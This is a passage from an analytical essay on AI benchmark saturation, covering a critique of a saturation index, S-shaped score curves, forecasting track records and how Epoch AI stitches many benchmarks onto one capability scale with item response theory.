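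The finding about private test sets is the easiest to overinterpret because, with only four private benchmarks, even a large benefit from keeping test sets private could go unnoticed. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% Wilson interval for the true saturation rate would run from 15% to 85%.

The study also measures saturation at only one point in time. All six hypotheses are about speed, but the index describes how tightly the top scores bunch together, so a benchmark that saturated in six months can get the same value as one that took five years. The selection rules probably affect the results as well, because a benchmark that developers dropped after two or three reports never entered the sample.

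Even benchmarks that seem resistant to saturation may not be. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that has stayed unsaturated for years, but in OpenAI's table from September 2026, five models score between 97.5% and 98.5% on its first version.

### How far to trust the index

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error of a score s. They divide s(1−s) by √n, where n is the number of items, instead of the usual n. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. If they divided by n, the largest benchmarks would have very small standard errors and would rarely count as saturated.

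Suppose a test has 400 items, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 88%. With √n (20) as the sample size, the standard error of the difference is 9.5 points, R is 0.42 and the index is 0.84, which is high. With the true n (400), the standard error is 2.1 points, R is 1.89 and the index is 0.03, which is low.

Some allowance for extra noise is reasonable, since related items and prompt wording make real errors larger than the simple formula gives. But replacing the number of items, n, with its square root is a very large allowance, because it multiplies the standard error by the fourth root of n, which is 4.5 for 400 items and 10 for 10,000. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions, the factor is 9.9, whereas Miller's correction for related questions on the same test was a factor of about 3.

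In the formula, R² is proportional to the sample-size term, so replacing √n with n multiplies R² by √n. Akhtar and colleagues publish the inputs for five benchmarks, which is enough to recalculate R² for them.

| Benchmark | Items | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
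| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

None of the five stays in its original category. In the paper's own sensitivity check, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) keep their category when the true n replaces √n, and 48.3% keep it when the third-best model is used instead of the fifth. The order of the benchmarks changes much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by how closely their top models score than for counting how many are saturated.

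Using the true n instead makes the saturation categories too strict. By the usual 95% test, two scores are indistinguishable when R is below 1.96, which corresponds to an index above 0.02. On MATH-500, R is 1.4 with the true n, so the test can't distinguish the first and fifth models, yet the corresponding index of 0.14 counts as low saturation.

The formula also has no term for closeness to the ceiling, although Akhtar and colleagues include this in their definition. LiveBench, where the top scores are around 79%, gets a higher index than MATH-500, where they are around 99%. The researchers describe LiveBench as stagnated. For the same gap between models, the index can even be higher when scores are further from the ceiling. On a 400-item test, a four-point gap gives an index of 0.84 when the scores are 92% and 88%, but 0.94 when they are 52% and 48%.

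OpenAI's table lists five scores for FrontierMath Tier 4: 97.6%, 87.8%, 87.8%, 83.0% and 73.2%. With 41 problems, these scores give a saturation index of 0.18, which counts as low, even though the best model missed only one problem. The index can be low when one model has nearly reached the maximum score, because the other models' scores are still spread out below it.

Finally, the index is calculated partly from the number of items, so if two tests have the same top scores, the longer one always gets the lower value. At least part of the reported link between test size and saturation therefore comes from the formula, and the link isn't independent evidence that longer tests take longer to saturate.

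### What makes scores rise and level off

As a benchmark gets older, models become more capable and developers have more time to train for it, so age is a proxy for several things at once. Akhtar and colleagues favour repeated exposure as the explanation but acknowledge that their analysis doesn't identify the mechanism. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute saturation both to more capable models and to test data that probably ended up in training.

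Real gains in capability clearly drive much of the saturation, and they come in jumps. On the podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, lists three jumps. Around the time of GPT-4, models mastered many of the easier question-answering tasks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then saturated some mathematics benchmarks all at once. The latest jump came when coding agents began to work reliably. How long a benchmark lasts therefore depends partly on how hard it is relative to what models can do after the next jump. GPQA dates from late 2023, before reasoning models, and lasted about two years by Burnham's account.

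FrontierMath's Tier 4 provides unusually good evidence that a rise in scores was not due to leaks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version of Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should have done better on the 28. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those (18%) and 10 of the 20 held-out problems (50%), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%. The held-out problems may be easier, and the samples are small, but leaks would have produced the opposite difference. Two Claude models from Anthropic, which had no such access, later scored 87.8% on the revised version.

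Public benchmarks do leak. Akhtar and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and colleagues that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. They also cite an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of real test questions with suspicious accuracy. But keeping a test set private can't prevent saturation if models are truly improving, as Tier 4 shows. This may be why private test sets seem to give little protection in the study of 60 benchmarks. Another possible reason is that the study included only four private test sets.

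Training aimed at a test is harder to detect, because it can produce real skill that is limited to the test's format or subject. One way to check is to write new items of the same kind. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that old vulnerabilities had appeared in the models' training data, so it built a version from vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and Sol 5.5%.

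This large drop has at least three possible explanations. The models may have memorised old attacks, training on many similar cases may have taught them methods that work less well on recent software, or the new vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit. Only a comparison with a model that could not have seen either set would distinguish between these explanations. A combined scale offers a different, partial check, because a model trained for one benchmark should do better on it than its scores on other benchmarks predict.

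Faulty items hold scores down, so a benchmark can level off while models are still improving. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the final figure was 42%.

Small test sets make the top models indistinguishable sooner, though they don't make scores rise faster. On FrontierMath Tier 4, each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points. The gap between 97.6% and 87.8% is four problems, or about 1.7 standard errors if the errors are independent, so even a ten-point lead falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The problems a model solves can also vary between runs. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems in total.

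### When a saturated benchmark means a mastered task

Akhtar and colleagues argue that top scores near a benchmark's ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task, if the benchmark is sound and measures a clearly defined ability. The evidence is strongest when models do equally well on new items of the same kind and their few remaining errors come from faults in the test. High scores on SWE-bench Verified are weaker evidence of mastery, because models passed some items that they should have found almost impossible.

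A high benchmark score also shows mastery only of the kinds of questions in the benchmark. Burnham is fairly sure that a model with a high score on GPQA Diamond can answer similar questions, but doing science at the level of a PhD involves more than answering short questions with known answers.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra had missed only one problem on FrontierMath Tier 4, but it scored 3% on this test, or about two problems.

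A model can master a benchmark without a perfect score. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one grade-school problem from GSM8K wrong. The problem is close to a trick question, and people get it wrong too. Epoch AI suspects that such mistakes matter little in practice, because a model is more likely to catch its own mistake during a longer task.

A saturated benchmark still gives a lower limit on what models can do. Burnham argues that even one saturated at release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite list of tasks that models can now complete.

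## What goes wrong when a long-run trend is drawn from one benchmark?

A benchmark that stays useful for two years can't show a five-year trend, and it distorts the trend it does show. If capability grows at a steady pace, the score on one benchmark is flat at first, then climbs steeply, then flattens again, so the apparent take-off and slowdown both come from the test.

### Steady progress looks like an S

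Suppose that the capability of frontier models rises by r points a year. After t years it is C₀ + rt, where C₀ is the starting level, and the expected score is

score = σ(α(C₀ + rt − D)).

This is the score-capability curve with time in place of capability on the horizontal axis. The score s rises by about αr·s(1−s) a year, where α is the benchmark's slope and r is the frontier's yearly gain in ECI points. The rise is fastest at 50% and close to zero near 0% and 100%. The table shows a benchmark with a slope of 0.215 per ECI point when the frontier gains 14 points a year. Time zero is when the score reaches 50%.

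| Time | Expected score | Gain over the last six months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months before | 1.1% | – |
| 12 months before | 4.7% | 3.6 points |
| 6 months before | 18.2% | 13.5 points |
| Midpoint | 50.0% | 31.8 points |
| 6 months after | 81.8% | 31.8 points |
| 12 months after | 95.3% | 13.5 points |
| 18 months after | 98.9% | 3.6 points |

Capability rises by seven points from each row to the next, but anyone who watched only the score would think progress had sped up almost ninefold and then slowed by the same factor.

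*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the benchmark score a model can attain after all its training also follows an S-curve in the logarithm of the compute used for pre-training, the first and longest stage. The curve's calibration error was 2.2% on data not used to fit it, compared with 3.6% for a baseline that ignored compute.

Real progress is less steady than in the table, but the bend is easy to see in Epoch AI's scores for OTIS Mock AIME, a competition math test.

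| Model | Released | ECI | OTIS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.7 | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 7% |
| o1 (medium) | December 2024 | 140.8 | 73% |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | 149.6 | 91% |

Capability sped up in late 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but the OTIS score greatly exaggerates the change. For each ECI point, the OTIS score rose by 1.4 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6.1 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and 2.0 between o1 and GPT-5. The ECI rose about 6.5 times as fast in the second half of 2024 as in the 15 months before, while the OTIS score rose 28 times as fast. The ECI's pace then fell by a little over a third, and the OTIS score's pace by almost four fifths.

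### How long a benchmark stays useful

Suppose that a benchmark is useful while the best models score between 5% and 95%. At 95% the odds are 19 to 1, so the log-odds are ln(19), and at 5% they are −ln(19). Log-odds rise by α for each point of capability, so capability has to rise by 2·ln(19)/α, or about 5.9/α, to cross the range. Dividing by the pace of progress gives the time this takes:

useful life in years = 2·ln(19)/(α × yearly capability gain).

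OTIS scores have covered nearly the whole range, from 6% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 91% for GPT-5 (high) in August 2025. The slope is about 0.215 per ECI point, so a model's expected score rises from 5% to 95% over about 27 ECI points. Frontier models cover that distance in roughly 2 years if they gain 14 ECI points a year, and in 4.6 years if they gain 6.

The actual climb from 6% to 91% took only 15 months. One reason is that GPT-5 is 21 ECI points above GPT-4o, a gain of 17 points a year. The slope is also uncertain. The 6% and 91% scores alone imply a slope of 0.24, which would shrink the window to 25 points.

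The benchmark's difficulty doesn't appear in the formula. A harder test becomes useful later, but it doesn't stay useful for longer unless its items also vary more in difficulty. WeirdML has a shallow slope of 0.08, which gives it a window of 74 points. At 14 points a year, that window lasts more than five years.

The formula does include the pace of progress, which makes an acceleration harder to detect. If progress doubles in speed, every benchmark's useful life halves, so each benchmark provides a shorter record during the period when a long one is most needed.

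### Progress that the floor hides

Models can improve for years while their score on a benchmark stays at the floor. Suppose the best model gets 0 of 200 items right. Its true success rate is then probably below 1.5%, which puts its log-odds below −4.2. If log-odds rise by 3 a year, as in the first table, a score of 50% is at least 1.4 years away, but it could be ten years away. The rate of increase is also unknown for a new benchmark, so even the minimum of 1.4 years is a guess.

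Ho and colleagues, citing Owen (2024), say that language model performance is especially hard to forecast before scores reach the steep part of the curve. Forecasters using a new benchmark often have only those early scores. Similarly, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits S-curves to models' scores within individual training runs and gets more stable fits by leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU hours.

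ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a score can leave the floor. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes it as a set of turn-based environments that a model has to explore to find out what the goal is. They resemble small video games without instructions. At its launch in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) put humans at 100% and frontier AI at 0.26%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists four frontier models, with scores from 0.00% to 0.37%. In April, Semafor reported that top models were still below 1%. These are the later records on the standard test setup:

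| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | −5.6 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 1.5 |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December score. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a "provider adapter", software that carries the model's reasoning over from one move to the next. In July, Alberto had noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the trend on the chart continued, the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year. This extrapolation was right for models with an adapter but somewhat too fast for the standard setup.

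Much of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores comes from the test setup. In the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action and scored 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarised old context instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter. In log-odds, the two changes to Sol's setup raised its score by 2.0, two thirds of the gain from Sol to Astra on the standard setup. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% therefore mixes the effect of a better model with that of a better setup. The fair comparisons are 7.8% with 62.7% and 38.3% with 99.9%.

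It is less clear whether the rest of the rise is general progress. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, had said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's score to stronger logical reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format was public and could have trained for it. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It was also statistically tied there with Fable 5, which it beat by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3.

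### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

A related debate concerns "emergent" abilities. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models acquire some abilities suddenly as they grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ability is emergent in this sense if models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and much better beyond it. If this happens often, we cannot tell from a flat score what the next model will be able to do.

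Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness often comes from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time) and the model gets no credit unless every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the chance of getting one token right, raised to the power of 20. As the chance per token rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the score rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many sudden jumps became smooth curves when they gave partial credit.

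ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule has a similar effect. On each level, the model's score is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the model needed, squared and capped at 100%. A model that matches the human gets 100%, one that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. But the rule doesn't explain the low scores at launch. ARC Prize planned to limit models to five times the human's number of actions, so any solved level would earn at least 4%. The best model's average of 0.37% would then mean that it solved fewer than a tenth of the levels, weighted by importance.

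The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that one of the smooth metrics used by Schaeffer and colleagues gives credit to wrong answers that look right. By a count of wrong digits, for example, 9,096 is as close to 4,096 as 4,095 is. The survey also questions the score they used to detect emergence. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would fall below their threshold, despite the obvious jump at the end.

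Other researchers tested the claim with continuous metrics and still found jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models assigned to the right answer on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice test. That probability began to rise only once the pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. Someone tracking the loss could therefore notice progress while the benchmark score is still flat.

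*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models that differed only in their random starting values. On tasks such as adding numbers longer than those in the training data, the results fell into two clusters, success and failure, even under a continuous metric. Larger models were more likely to succeed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism. In models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, ten of each size, abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned which parts of the text to attend to for a task. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found sudden changes in several continuous measures at once.

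So all-or-nothing scoring explains some jumps but not all. But the later evidence comes mostly from small models and single skills, whereas a benchmark averages over many items. If those items depend on different skills that models acquire at different times, the total score can rise smoothly even when models acquire each skill suddenly. Scores are most likely to jump on a benchmark whose items all depend on one skill.

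### Why a rush of saturated benchmarks doesn't prove acceleration

When several benchmarks saturate within a few months, it is tempting to conclude that progress has sped up. But the date when a benchmark saturates depends on its slope and difficulty as well as on the pace of progress. A model reaches 90% when its capability is ln(9)/α, or 2.2/α, above the benchmark's difficulty. Consider three invented benchmarks:

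| Difficulty (ECI) | Slope | Capability at which the score reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.10 | 162.0 |
| 150 | 0.20 | 161.0 |
| 154 | 0.30 | 161.3 |

If frontier models gain a steady 14 points a year, they reach the midpoints of the three benchmarks over the course of a year but pass 90% on all three within four weeks, even though their progress has not accelerated.

Real benchmarks may well bunch together like this. Designers tend to aim a new test somewhat above the best current models, so tests from the same period often have similar difficulties. An acceleration can also go unnoticed if the newer tests are much harder than the older ones. Saturation dates are good evidence about the pace only when the slopes and relative difficulties are known, and a benchmark's relative difficulty can't be determined from its scores alone.

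### What a log-odds plot can and can't repair

The simplest fix is to plot log-odds instead of raw scores. If capability grows steadily, log-odds rise linearly, by αr a year, so a bend in the plot should mean that the pace of growth has changed.

On ARC-AGI-3, the record rose by 7 points between March and GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July, then by another 55 points by September. In log-odds, the two gains are nearly equal, at 3.1 and 3.0. By this measure, models progressed about as much while scores were near the floor as they did during the later jump.

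The figure of 3.1 is fragile, however, because small changes in a score near zero always produce large changes in log-odds. GPT-5.4 scored 0.26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37%, a difference of 0.11 percentage points but 0.35 in log-odds. On a 50-item test where log-odds rise by 3 a year, going from one right answer to two looks like almost three months of progress. Going from two wrong answers to one has the same effect.

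A misjudged ceiling does more harm because it creates a false trend instead of noise. From the midpoint onwards, the true log-odds of the steadily improving models in the first table rise by 1.5 every six months. If a tenth of the items are impossible but an analyst assumes a ceiling of 100%, the analyst will find gains of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3 and conclude that progress is stalling. If the analyst assumes a ceiling of 90% when it is really 100%, progress will falsely appear to accelerate. The first gain comes out as 2.1 instead of 1.5, and six months later the score is above the supposed maximum.

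Even far from the floor and ceiling, a model's log-odds on one benchmark partly reflect that benchmark's peculiarities. Ho and colleagues tested how well the log-odds from single benchmarks predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond and 0.85 for their combined scale. The median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. R² was negative for SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, meaning the predictions were worse than giving every model the average. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, so that could be luck.

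Converting scores to log-odds doesn't extend the period that one benchmark can track either. A gain of 1 in log-odds corresponds to about 5 ECI points on OTIS and 12.5 on WeirdML, so an analyst has to work out how the two benchmarks compare before continuing one's trend line with the other's.

### How past forecasts turned out

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the forecasts for June 2022 with the results. The forecasters had expected 12.7% on MATH, but the actual score was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until about 2025. On MMLU they had expected 57.1%, and the score was about 68%. The forecasters had considered both results very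 unlikely. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on a test of robustness to manipulated images.

The forecasting platform limited how much uncertainty people could express, which may have made some forecasts too narrow. But that can't be the whole explanation. Steinhardt also commissioned the forecasting group Samotsvety, which had no such limit, to predict the MATH score in 2026, and the score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast.

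Scores close to the floor probably made MATH harder to forecast. A reader of Steinhardt's post recalled that only GPT-2 and GPT-3 had results on MATH at the time, and that scores on another benchmark, LAMBADA, had once risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023, made when MATH scores were about 50%, did much better. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He had also just seen the first round of forecasts fail, so the better starting point may not explain all of the improvement.

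A later survey by AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers, to predict what benchmark scores would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results. The table adds the 2021 forecast for MATH and converts the gains to log-odds. For FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, the starting score includes OpenAI's o3, which was announced around the time the survey began.

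| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Expected gain in log-odds | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (2021–22) | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The worst underestimate was in the case where the starting score was closest to the floor, and the only overestimate was in the case where it was closest to the ceiling. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what we would expect if people extrapolate raw scores that follow an S-curve.

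The forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified shows how much a projection depends on the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score a model can reach. Some forecasters reasoned that scores on the steep part of an S-curve usually keep climbing until the benchmark saturates, which they expected at around 90%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down to about 80%, partly because models had between them solved 87% of the tasks. But if models could pass none of the tasks that OpenAI's later audit found faulty, the ceiling would be about 84%, and a score of 88% would have been impossible. The combined 87% suggests that models did pass some of the faulty tasks, so the ceiling for a single model is uncertain.

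Some forecasters predicted scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82 on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems.

The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%, and appears to be its most accurate. But many problems in that version were faulty, and if models could solve none of those, they solved about 71% of the sound ones. In that case, the forecasters predicted the score almost exactly but underestimated how many of the sound problems models could solve.

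## How can many benchmarks be put on one capability scale?

Two benchmarks can share a scale if at least one model has been tested on both. That model's two scores show how much harder one benchmark is than the other, so researchers can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Stitching makes these comparisons across dozens of benchmarks and hundreds of models at once.

### Linking two tests through one model

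Suppose that three models have taken two tests, and that both tests have a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | – |
| B | 90% | 10% |
| C | – | 60% |

With a slope of 1, a model's log-odds on a test equal its capability minus the test's difficulty. When two models take the same test, the difficulty cancels, so the gap between their log-odds equals the gap between their capabilities. On the easy test, the log-odds are −1.386 for A and 2.197 for B, so B is 3.58 ahead of A. On the hard test, they are −2.197 for B and 0.405 for C, so C is 2.60 ahead of B. C is therefore about 6.2 ahead of A, although A and C never took the same test.

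B's scores also give the difference in difficulty between the tests. B's log-odds fall from 2.197 on the easy test to −2.197 on the hard one, so the hard test is 4.39 units harder. If we set the easy test's difficulty to 0, A has a capability of −1.39, B has 2.20 and C has 4.80. We can now fill in the two empty cells of the table. C's expected score on the easy test is σ(4.80), or 99.2%, and A's expected score on the hard test is σ(−1.39 − 4.39), or 0.3%. Giving A and C the same test would have been little help in comparing them, because C would be near the ceiling of the easy test and A near the floor of the hard one.

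The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B, so an error in B's scores matters a great deal. In the next table, only B's score on the easy test is different.

| B's score on the easy test | Gap between the tests | C's lead over A | C's expected score on the easy test | A's expected score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.93 | 5.72 | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 4.39 | 6.19 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
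| 95% | 5.14 | 6.93 | 99.6% | 0.1% |

C's lead over B stays at 2.60 throughout because it comes from the hard test alone. If B had scored 50% on the easy test, a five-point error would have moved the link by only 0.2. The best linking models score in the middle of the range on both tests, which is possible only if the two tests are fairly close in difficulty.

If each test has 200 items, the standard error of the link through B is 0.33. Ten linking models with similar scores and independent errors would cut it to 0.11. More items would also reduce it, but only other linking models can correct the link if B is unusually good at the easy test's subject. Errors also build up along a chain. Four links in a row, each through one model like B, would have a combined standard error of 0.67.

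If the slopes are unknown, at least two shared models are needed to link the tests. Suppose models P and Q are run on both tests, and their log-odds differ by 2.0 on the easy test and by 1.0 on the hard one. The capability gap between P and Q is the same on both tests, so the easy test must be twice as steep.

In practice, the links between benchmarks can be weak. In Epoch AI's published scores for three mathematics tests, no model has a score on both GSM8K (grade-school problems) and FrontierMath, so OTIS Mock AIME, the competition test, has to connect them. Dozens of model versions have scores on both OTIS and FrontierMath, but only five have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS. Those five score between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS, close to the lowest possible score. If both slopes were 1, GPT-4's scores would make OTIS 7.0 units harder than GSM8K, but Gemini 1.5 Flash's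 would make it only 4.7 units harder. The ECI doesn't have to rely on these five models, because it includes other benchmarks that help link the easy tests to the hard ones.

### From school exams to AI models

School examiners faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because students who take different exams need comparable marks and the exams are never equally hard. Examiners can link two exams by putting some of the same questions in both or by having some students take both. Item response theory (IRT) turns this into a general method. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes IRT as a set of techniques for estimating respondents' abilities and items' difficulties together, using each respondent's result on each item.

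In the simplest version, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, every item has the same slope, as in the example with A, B and C. Later versions let the slope vary and add a floor for guessing. Researchers then developed equating, a way to keep scores comparable from one exam to the next. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a capability scale covering 782 AI models to measure how fast AI prices are falling for a given level of quality, and it cites Frederic Lord's 1980 work on equating as a basis for that scale.

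Classical IRT starts from individual answers, but Ho and colleagues use each model's average score on each benchmark, so a model's answers to MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions become one number. They chose this because many benchmarks publish only average scores, and they wanted as wide a range of difficulty as possible. This let them cover more benchmarks, and a longer period, than earlier attempts to apply IRT to language models.

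One drawback of this choice is that the S-curve becomes an approximation. Suppose that every item on a test follows a logistic curve with a slope of 1, but half the items have a difficulty of −2 and half have a difficulty of 2. Models with capabilities of 0, 2 and 4 have expected scores of 50%, 74% and 94%. If all the items had a difficulty of 0, the scores would be 50%, 88% and 98%. Mixing difficulties makes the curve shallower, so a benchmark's slope reflects how much its items vary in difficulty. The mixed curve is also not exactly logistic, because its log-odds rise by 1.05 over the first two units of capability and by 1.69 over the next two, rather than at a constant rate.

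Using whole-benchmark scores also makes the result depend on how designers group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit, even though the questions and answers would be the same. A least-squares fit also gives a 50-problem test as much weight as one with thousands of questions.

Item-level data also lets researchers drop individual questions that are too easy. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates a slope and a difficulty for every item, with a guessing floor that depends only on the number of answer options. It counts an item as saturated if the three most capable reference models all get it right, and estimates each model's capability from the remaining items. It holds the item parameters at their original values so that the new estimates stay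 on the old scale.

Item-level and benchmark-level methods seem to rank models similarly. *Messier* (2026) fitted Rasch's equal-slope model to the results of individual tasks and compared the ranking with Epoch AI's. Across 74 models, the rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical order. The two scales use different sets of benchmarks, so some of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks rather than the level of detail. A rank correlation also can't show whether the methods agree on the size of the gaps between models.

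### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho and colleagues applied the logistic curve to every model and benchmark in their data:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

Ho and colleagues give each model a capability C_m, and each benchmark a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. They compare this to chess, where puzzles can have Elo ratings just as players do. The fit doesn't use models' release dates or the computing power behind them, so any rise in estimated capability over time comes from the scores.

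Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. More than 80% of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark have no score. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own evaluations, which test models in a consistent way, and others come from outside sources, whose setups can differ from one model to the next. The researchers left out systems built to do well on one benchmark, such as the many specialised agents for SWE-bench Verified, because these seldom have scores on other benchmarks and their results would overstate general capability. They also dropped every model with three or fewer scores, because so few scores give little information about how the benchmarks compare.

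The 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes make 255 unknowns. Two are set by convention, which leaves 253 to estimate, with about five scores for each.

The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all to make the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. This is least squares, and it takes a few seconds. The computer also adds a small penalty for large values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula from earlier versions of the ECI:

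Σ(predicted − observed)² + 0.1/(M + 2B − 2) × (Σα_b² + ΣD_b² + ΣC_m²),

where M is the number of models and B is the number of benchmarks. M + 2B − 2 is the number of free unknowns, so the penalty is about 0.1 times their average square.

The penalty makes little difference for most models, but it matters for a model with only perfect scores. Suppose a model gets 100% on five benchmarks, all with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. Minimizing the squared error alone would raise its estimated capability without limit, because a higher estimate always brings the predicted scores closer to 100%. With 253 unknowns, the penalty stops the estimate at 4.0, where the predicted scores are 98.2%.

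### Where the zero and the unit come from

The scores alone can't determine the numbers on the scale. In the example with A, B and C, we could add 100 to every capability and difficulty. Model C would then have a capability of 104.80 and the hard test a difficulty of 104.39. The difference would still be 0.41, so the expected score would still be 60%.

The scale's unit is also arbitrary. If we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope, C's lead over the hard test becomes 0.81, the slope becomes 0.5, and their product is still 0.405. In symbols, α(C − D) = (α/2)(2C − 2D). Without the penalty, infinitely many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes would predict the same scores and so fit the data equally well.

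Ho and colleagues fix the scale's zero by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0, and they fix its unit by setting WinoGrande's slope to 1. A model's capability is then its expected log-odds on WinoGrande. GPT-5 at its "high" setting has a capability of 2.65, which corresponds to an expected WinoGrande score of 93%, and GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, which corresponds to 83%.

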